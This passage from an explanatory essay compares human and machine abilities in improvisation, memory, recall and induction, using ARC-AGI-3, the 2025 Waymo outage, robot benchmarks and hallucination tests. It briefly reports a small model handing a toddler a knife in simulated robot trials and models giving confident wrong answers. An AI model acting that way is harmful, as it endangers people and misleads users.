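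All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the word test measures only how different the ideas are, not whether they are useful. Still, the results suggest that in the committee's example, a hundred people would probably rewrite a paragraph in a wider range of ways than a model would, although the model could produce a hundred versions faster than anyone could read them.

### Games without instructions

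The best test of the ability to find a new procedure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released to succeed the puzzle sets ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which the player acts on with some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicks on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

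The designers tried to make experience with other games useless by leaving out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and by avoiding games that resembled existing ones or each other. They also aimed for levels that random key presses would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. The Foundation tests leading models on 55 unpublished games, so developers cannot train models on them directly.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an agent completes,

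level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and an agent that beats the baseline can score only slightly above 100%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much.

In a game with five levels, the level weights add up to 15. If an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and never finishes level 4, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%.

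Squaring heavily penalizes inefficient play. An agent that completed every level of every game but took four times as many actions as the baseline would score only about 6%. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent failed to solve the games or that it solved them slowly.

When the Foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. The Foundation excluded games that did not meet this standard. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median result among only the people who finished it. A typical visitor to the testing centre would therefore score below 100%.

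When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The best verified result in July was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

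| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

An agent that finished every level with about one-eighth more actions than the baseline would score 79%. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

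GPT-6 Astra did this by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up to track the game and plan its moves. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a system that makes models work this way. The model writes the rules it has inferred as a computer program, and the system checks the program against every move so far. If the program predicts something that did not happen, the model revises it. Once the predictions are right, the model can try out plans in the program before making a move.

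With two Claude models, Schema scored 99% on the 25 public games. These games are easier than the private ones, and Zeng and colleagues used a second model to replay any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Smaller systems can use similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test their guesses with short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files. They ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

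The scoring favours machines in one respect. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can test thousands of plans inside its own program without adding to its action count, while a person has to imagine them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, and people solve most of the games in a few minutes. The result shows that the agent learned an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than people did, which is what the test measures, but not that it did so more cheaply.

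### Whether the adapted setup is fair

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher with the adapted setup than with the standard one. The setups differ in their harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) makes the same distinction when reporting the 100% result.

The standard setup discards a model's private reasoning after each action and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and shortens the history when it grows too long.

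OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measured the effect of letting a model keep its reasoning. The official setup discarded that reasoning, and also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level under that setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to a Chinese news report on the experiment, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). With the changes, the model wrote about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to work out the game afresh before every move.

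In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the high September score to the harness, the software around the model. As the Foundation reasonably warned when it launched the test, a harness can contain strategies that its human designers worked out, and the score then partly measures the designers. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

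The adapted setup is different because it contains no strategies for the games. It gives the model a memory of its own reasoning, which a person in the testing centre also has. A test that made people forget their plans after every move would not fairly measure human flexibility, so the adapted score is better for comparing people with machines. It is less useful for ranking companies, since the setup was designed for OpenAI's models and Claude Fable 5.2 has no matching score.

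### The stalled cars of San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked the road, according to Hoodline (2025), a local news site. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that some froze mid-ride. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded one intersection and a human Uber driver had swerved between them to get past.

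The event closely resembles the committee's telephone exchange, although the cars did have a procedure. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo could not keep up with these requests. The power failure also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and a car without a connection cannot reach remote staff.

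Such a system can jam quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power failure raises the number received to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request is answered only after half an hour. Each waiting car may also block others, which then need help.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. It later announced a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars more information about regional power failures. Engineers added this flexibility after the event, which is how the committee thought machines acquired it.

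This is only one incident, and nobody measured how well human drivers coped with the same intersections. Deciding when to depart from a procedure is also a matter of judgment, and Waymo had a reason to limit improvisation, because the kind of bad idea that loses a program a few points in a puzzle game can kill someone in traffic.

The failure does illustrate one advantage of people, also found in the studies of divergent thinking, which is that they differ from one another. Waymo's cars ran the same software and depended on the same staff, so the same problem stopped many of them at once. Human drivers make different decisions, and some will probably find a way through. A fleet of identical machines provides less insurance against complete breakdown, even if each machine is as flexible as a person.

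### Robots, dishes and laundry

Language models can now improvise to some extent when controlling a body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

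GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. All the models walked the robot to its goal every time. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

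People did not take this test, and some of the failures may come from the simulated hands. A person controlling the same robot by writing code might not do much better with the laundry. Other experiments point to weaknesses in improvisation itself. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. After a hint about how to hold the pot, the model lifted it with both hands.

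In the same report, researchers removed GPT-6 Astra's record of its past actions. With the record, Astra put a block into a box in all four test arrangements. Without it, Astra succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed movement. Four arrangements are very few, but the ARC-AGI-3 results also indicate that an agent needs to remember what it has tried in order to sensibly try something else.

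Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the body. With such a controller, a model can improvise a plan but can only use the movements the controller provides.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in text and in a simulated robot body across six everyday situations. When the models read a description of a situation, they nearly always responded safely. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use, but that does not explain away the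 difference between the models' behaviour in text and in the robot.

Robots can do much better at tasks they have practised. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes how, within months, robots mastered the difficult household challenges he had devised, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. A person performs the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and engineers train a network on the recordings. This is an impressive way to teach a skill, but it is little evidence that robots can improvise, because people have already demonstrated the solution.

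Robot software is improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates such software, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed only for robots. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

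### The Un-Fitts list and the verdicts

In 2002 four researchers, including David Woods, proposed the Un-Fitts list as a reply to the committee. They thought the original list drew too much attention to human shortcomings (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002, *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*). Their list sets out what people and machines need from each other. It describes a machine's adaptability to change as low and "goal-limited" and a person's as high and "goal-driven", so machines need people to stabilise them when the world changes.

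"Low" no longer describes how well the best agents improvise on a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as the people who had solved them, and it used one general model for all the games. The committee's machines would have needed a designer to foresee each game. On digital problems where an agent can try things and see the results, machines have overtaken people at improvisation as the committee defined it. People as a group still provide more variety, at least on the evidence of models up to 2025.

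The "goal-limited" part is harder to test. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover what counts as winning, so agents can evidently set intermediate goals that nobody gave them. But the Foundation tells the model in its instructions that it is playing a game and should win. The test cannot show whether an agent would decide that the game was not worth playing, a decision that human players didn't have to make either.

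Item 3 still holds for physical work. The best general model failed in 39 of 100 episodes of mostly simple tasks after practising each task, and none of the models could do the laundry. No matched human baseline exists for these tasks, so the size of the gap between people and machines is unknown. The San Francisco power failure also fits the claim that machines need people when conditions change, but it happened a year before the latest of these results and involved cars designed to be cautious.

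## Storing information and recalling relevant facts

Item 4 covered recall as well as long-term storage. Fitts and colleagues described an experienced controller who could recall similar emergencies when a new one arose, including some the controller had "merely heard about".

The item covers how much a memory can hold, how reliably it can retrieve a fact on request, and whether it brings up the right fact without a request. A machine could therefore hold far more than a person and still lack the ability the committee described.

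### How much a person remembers

In 1986, Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research published the best-known measurement of human memory in bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Merkle explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could raise the score. To allow for guessing, Landauer often compared these scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

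As a simplified example, suppose a passage takes 30 seconds to read and 100 true-or-false questions cover everything in it. People who have not read it get 50 right by guessing, and readers get 80. Readers would score 80 if they knew 60 answers and guessed the other 40, so they have retained about 60 bits, or 2 bits per second of reading.

Landauer found that people remembered close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that comes to about 3 billion bits, or a little under 400 megabytes. Merkle puts the total at somewhat over a billion bits and considers that estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

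Other estimates are much higher because they count synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has between 10 trillion and a quadrillion of them, and some researchers have assumed that each can store a few bits. Merkle trusts Landauer's figure more because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knows how much each synapse adds to memory.

Landauer's figure could still be too low, since it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which can last a long time. One researcher who had practised searching for particular shapes over about 70 sessions still found them much faster than unfamiliar ones 22 years later, after some retraining. People can also take in facts faster than 2 bits a second if they try. In 2018 the record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took less than 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second, but had to retain the order for only about five minutes.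 Even a lifetime of memorising at that rate would add up to only about 3 gigabytes.

### How much a machine stores

An ordinary one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, more than 2,000 times Landauer's total. A disk returns exactly what someone saved on it, but only to a user or program that has its location. A language model is closer to human memory because it stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

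In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information each parameter can hold. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Random sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict one only by memorising it. For example, writing down 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities takes 704 bits. If a trained model predicts the sequence so well that 4 more bits are enough to identify it, the model has stored the other 700. The researchers added up these savings and enlarged the training set until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

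For a model with a trillion parameters, the sum is

1,000,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 3.6 trillion bits = 450 gigabytes

This is a long extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with fewer than 7 million parameters. The figure also depends on the data and the network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier research, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for networks that memorised random labels.

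| Store | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at 2 bits a second for 70 years | 3 billion | 0.4 gigabytes |
| A person, at 3 bits per synapse | 30 trillion to 3 quadrillion | 4 to 400 terabytes |
| An ordinary disk | 8 trillion | 1 terabyte |
| A trillion-parameter model, at 0.78 bits per parameter | 0.78 trillion | 98 gigabytes |
| A trillion-parameter model, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 trillion | 450 gigabytes |

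Only the synapse estimate gives people a larger memory than the model, and it is the least comparable with the others. It measures hardware capacity, while Landauer and Morris both measured how much information a test could recover. Measuring hardware capacity would also overstate a language model's memory. Morris and colleagues found that a 16-bit parameter stored about 3.5 bits of information, and a 32-bit parameter only about 3.8. By the measures based on recovery, the model holds at least 200 times as much as a person, and probably over 1,000 times.

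The calculation leaves out how each side learns. Landauer's subjects retained their 2 bits a second after a brief exposure, while a model usually has to process a fact many times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The calculation also omits anything a model can work out without having stored it. A model that has learned to multiply can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ even if the answer never appeared in its training data.

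A model's memory is large, but small compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text. It has to lose most of the details and keep recurring patterns, which affects how it answers questions.

### Recall from a model's weights

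Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Chad. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these lists by combining them with each other and with the layer's weights. Through these updates, the list for "Chad" gains information associated with the country in the training text. The model then scores the possible next tokens and gives the start of "N'Djamena" by far the highest score.

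The model does this without looking up a record, because the fact is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. When asked for the birth year of a minor architect who appeared only once or twice in the training text, it calculates probabilities for possible answers in the same way. It has learned that a year usually follows "born in", and perhaps that architects in this style mostly worked around 1900. It may give 1874 a probability of 12% and 1871 a probability of 9%, and write one of them as fluently as it would a well-known date. AI researchers call such invented facts hallucinations.

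A model can also write that it does not know, but developers have to train it to do so, and the usual tests discourage this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the problem to most benchmarks giving points only for correct answers. On such a benchmark, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

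### Guessing and declining to answer

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are meant to be ones that only an expert in the field could answer. The model being tested has no documents or search tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

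Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of all responses that are wrong. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 15% of its responses were wrong.

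The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Under this rule, the guess with a 10% chance of success loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only if the chance is above 50%.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported much lower rates for Google's models. The other figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, or follow from the net scores. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded numbers.

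| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than most models, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Gemini 4 Argon rarely states a falsehood but answers only about half of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless. LFM3-1.7B, which appears to be a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test page, at 8%.

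Which model is better depends on how much harm an error would do. Someone choosing a film might prefer Astra, while someone checking a drug dose would probably be better off with a reference book and a model that declines to answer more often.

Recall has improved rapidly. In the first results, from 2025, the best models answered 39% of the questions correctly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

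### How well people know what they know

People often sense whether they know something before they can recall it. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people who had failed to recall an answer whether they would recognise it in a list. Their predictions were better than chance. People can also tell at once that they have never known some things, such as a stranger's telephone number.

People's sense of whether they know something is far from perfect. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and the odds that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were wrong much more often than once in a hundred times. People also invent memories. In a 1995 experiment, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read out lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". About 40% of the time, people recalled a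 related word that had not been on the list, such as "sleep". A model may invent a date for a similar reason, since in both cases the error fits the pattern of what came before.

None of these experiments gives a rate that can be compared with Astra's 59% or Argon's 4%. Hart's subjects predicted whether they would recognise an answer, and Fischhoff's had to choose one. A fair comparison would give people the AA-Omniscience questions with the same instructions and penalty. It would need experts as well as ordinary adults, because most adults would have to decline nearly every question, and declining is easy when a question is full of unfamiliar terms.

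### Searching a store of documents

A model does not have to rely on its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. It usually works like this:

1. The software cuts the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A network turns each passage into a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
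3. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector too.
4. The software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
5. The language model receives those passages and writes an answer from them.

To compare two vectors of length 1, the software multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results. With only two numbers in each vector, a question might be represented by (0.8, 0.6), a passage about runway closures by (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about parking fees by (1, 0). The runway passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the parking passage scores 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the software picks the runway passage first.

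Giving a language model passages retrieved by a search reduces invented facts and lets a user check the source. It fails when the search misses a passage the model needs, and the model may then fill in the missing information from what it learned in training. If an answer requires three passages and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all three only about 73% of the time.

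The search is weakest when the question and the source share few words. Suppose a dispatcher asks whether a fully loaded Boeing 747 can land tonight, and the decisive document says an inspector found a crack in the concrete at the eastern threshold. A brochure about the 747 may well score higher than that document. Engineers reduce the problem by also searching for exact words, rewording the question several ways, or letting an agent search again after reading the first results. A good search also depends on what the model has already learned, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request to search efficiently.

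### Reading everything at once

The model can read all the documents if they fit in its context, which is the text it can take in at one time. Gemini 4 Carbon's context holds a million tokens. The model finds information in its context through attention, which scores how well each token matches every earlier one. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which the model uses to average the information at those positions.

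Long texts make this harder, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose one relevant token has a match score of s and N irrelevant tokens each score zero. The relevant token then gets a weight of

e^s / (e^s + N)

The value of s might be 12 if the question repeats the source's wording, but 8 if the two are connected only by meaning.

| | 10,000 other tokens | 1,000,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
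| Same wording (s = 12) | 94% | 14% |
| Related meaning only (s = 8) | 23% | 0.3% |

Real models do much better than this because they make many such calculations in parallel and can learn to give sharper scores. But tests have found the same pattern. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half their score on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. These models are now well out of date, so the test is better evidence of how models fail on long texts than of how often they fail today.

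People cannot hold a million tokens in mind, but they can remember events they have lived through without doing so. In a 1975 study by Harry Bahrick and colleagues, people could still recognise the names and faces of their high-school classmates about 90% of the time up to 15 years later. They did much worse when they had to recall the names without any cue, since human memory, like a search engine, depends on having something to match.

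### Facts nobody asked for

The committee's controller had to recall an earlier emergency from the situation alone, without being asked whether the two were similar. Such unprompted recall is harder to test, because asking about a fact reveals that it matters.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models apply a preference that a user mentioned earlier in a conversation. A user might mention a dislike of flying, for example, and after some unrelated exchanges ask for ideas for a weekend away. After only ten exchanges, most of the ten models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. They did much better when reminded to consider what the user had said, so they could recall the preference but usually did not use it without a reminder.

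People have a similar weakness. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a military story and then try to solve a medical puzzle with the same solution. About 30% used the story without help, and roughly 75% solved the puzzle once the experimenters told them the story might be useful. The committee described an experienced controller's memory at its best, but ordinary people often fail to recall a helpful case they read a few minutes earlier.

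GDP.pdf, a more recent test by the company Surge AI, is closer to professional work. It uses 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, and the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or an exclusion. A model can therefore fail by overlooking an exception that the question did not mention. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets all those that apply. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came first in September with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2%.

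The pass rate understates how well the models do. Each document has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. The test also combines noticing what matters with reading and reasoning about charts. It does suggest that the best models still miss details in documents they have just read, but without a human score, we can't tell whether a professional would miss fewer.

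### Memory from one day to the next

A controller who handles a strange emergency on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, but a language model normally does not retain what it processed the day before, because its weights stop changing when training ends. The information from Monday was in the model's context, and a new session starts with an empty context.

Developers keep the weights fixed for several reasons. One set of weights serves many users, so a model that learned from one user's work could reveal that work to another. Training on new material can also damage what the model learned before, and a model that changed every day would need new safety tests each time.

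Engineers can store new information in a finished model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter for an adapter on one small language model and treats its estimates as lower bounds. At Landauer's rate, a person retains about 58,000 bits from an eight-hour day, which would fit into an adapter with about 29,000 parameters. Getting the information into the adapter is harder than finding room for it. The experiments took up to 16,000 training steps on random sequences, and storing a day's events word for word would not connect them to everything else the model has learned.

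Most agents instead use external memory. The agent writes notes to a file as it works, and the software loads or searches the file in a later session. When a long task fills the context, the software can also replace the older part with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how each summary in Codex, the company's coding agent, can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed. If each summary kept 90% of the remaining details, about 35% of the original details would be left after ten summaries.

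With Astra, Codex can keep notes without repeatedly condensing them into a single summary, and it can search earlier contexts. If the notes omit a requirement or a test result, the model can still find it in the old messages. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature that would become the default for Astra within weeks.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants' memory across sessions with 500 questions about long conversation histories. Some of the facts change, as when a user moves to another city, so the assistant has to use the latest version. Commercial assistants and models with long contexts were about 30% less accurate when they had to recall facts from many sessions. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and memory systems like the one in Codex address some of these failures.

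An agent with external memory can still fail to recall a relevant fact. Suppose an agent at an airport notes in March that the drain beside hangar 4 is blocked. In November, someone asks it to plan the next day's taxi routes, and the forecast is for heavy rain. The note matters because the rain will flood the taxiway by the hangar, but it mentions neither routes nor weather. Software that searches the notes for every request may rank it too low to retrieve. An agent that decides when to search has no reason to look for drains unless it has already thought of flooding. A ground controller who saw the taxiway under water last year would probably remember the flooding as soon as the forecast came in.

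### Verdicts on capacity, recall and relevance

Machines have overtaken people in storage capacity. A cheap disk holds thousands of times as much as a person does by Landauer's method of estimation, and a large language model probably holds hundreds of times as much or more. People have more capacity only if the brain's synapses store far more than anyone has recovered in a test. The committee would not have found this very damaging, since it had already granted that machines could have memories.

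Machines have also overtaken people at recalling facts on request. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of expert questions on 42 topics without access to documents, and no single person is an expert in all 42. An expert might still match it within one specialty. It is unclear whether models are better than people at recognising what they do not know, because models guess at rates ranging from 4% to 59% and people have not taken the same test.

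The committee's claim still holds for recalling, unprompted, a relevant fact learned on the job. This is the least certain of the three verdicts, because the clearest tests used old models and none compared them with experienced workers. The verdict rests mainly on how human memory and deployed models work. A person's memory changes with each day's work, and a situation can bring back an old event without a deliberate search. A deployed model can recall such an event only if it wrote the right note and a search finds it.

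## Reasoning inductively

Fitts's committee used "inductive reasoning" to mean forming new principles from "masses of empirical data", which no machine could do in 1951. Its example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory, although the committee thought many of the later refinements were probably deductions.

The definition covers achievements of very different difficulty, which should be judged separately. A machine may predict new cases accurately from many old ones even if no one can state the rule it uses. It may also find the rule behind a small puzzle without having contributed to science. Forming a new scientific principle, as Einstein did, is rare even among people.

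### Induction, deduction and Hume's problem

Inductive reasoning goes beyond its premises, so its conclusion can be false even when they are true. A controller who has seen 200 flights from one airline arrive late expects the next one to be late too, but it may land on time. Deduction only draws out what the premises already contain, so its conclusion must be true if they are. If every aircraft on a list is a jet, and a certain aircraft is on the list, then that aircraft is a jet.

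In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies induction. Logic does not, because there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow will be unlike every day before it. Experience does not either, since anyone who argues that induction will work because it has worked so far is assuming that the future will resemble the past. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume, but the problem is the same for people and machines, so it gives neither an advantage.

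Machine learning is induction in this basic sense. Engineers adjust a system until it fits a set of examples, then rely on it for new cases, though the examples don't guarantee that it will be correct on those. De Winter and Dodou were therefore right to call machine learning inductive reasoning, but the committee wanted new principles as well as predictions.

### How many examples are enough

Under certain assumptions, mathematicians can calculate how many examples a machine needs to learn a rule. Suppose the machine starts with a list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct. It receives m examples picked at random and discards every rule that gets any of them wrong. A bad rule can still survive if it happens to get all m examples right.

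Call a rule bad if it would be wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. The chance that a bad rule gets one random example right is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of getting all m right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is itself no more than e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is less than N × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below some small number δ, it is enough that

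m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk the user will accept of getting a worse rule.

Twenty yes-or-no choices define 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the number of examples needed is (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 337.2. After 338 examples, the user can be 95% confident that any surviving rule is right at least 95% of the time. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 14 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of N.

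The guarantee fails under distribution shift, or if the correct rule is not on the list. It also requires far more examples than deep networks need. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had about 60 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 1.9 billion possible settings, and the formula requires almost 9 billion photographs to guarantee an error rate of 15%. The network reached that rate with 1.2 million. The formula covers the worst case, in which training might produce any rule that fits the examples. Real training is more likely to produce some rules than others, and those rules happen to suit photographs.

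### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows why a learner must favour some rules over others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem loosely as follows: if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other.

Suppose a learner knows which of the first nine of ten flights were late and has to predict whether the tenth will be. Two patterns fit the first nine flights, one with the tenth late and one with it on time. If every pattern of late and on-time flights is equally likely, no person or machine can predict the tenth better than a coin toss.

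To do better at induction, a learner must have assumptions that fit the world. Researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias. A convolutional network has the built-in assumption that a wheel looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People have inductive biases too, such as expecting objects to still exist when out of sight.

The committee had pointed out that somebody must build the postulates into a machine that reasons deductively. Wolpert's theorem implies that a machine that reasons inductively also needs built-in assumptions, but these do not limit it in the way the committee thought. An engineer who does not know what a snowplow looks like can design a network around the assumption about wheels, and the network can still learn to recognise a snowplow.

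### Forecasting hurricanes

Traditional weather models are mostly deductive. They use the equations of physics to calculate what follows from the current state of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather instead. In a report by Michigan Public (2025), James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, explains that such models find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to extract.

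Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. The model now produces 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

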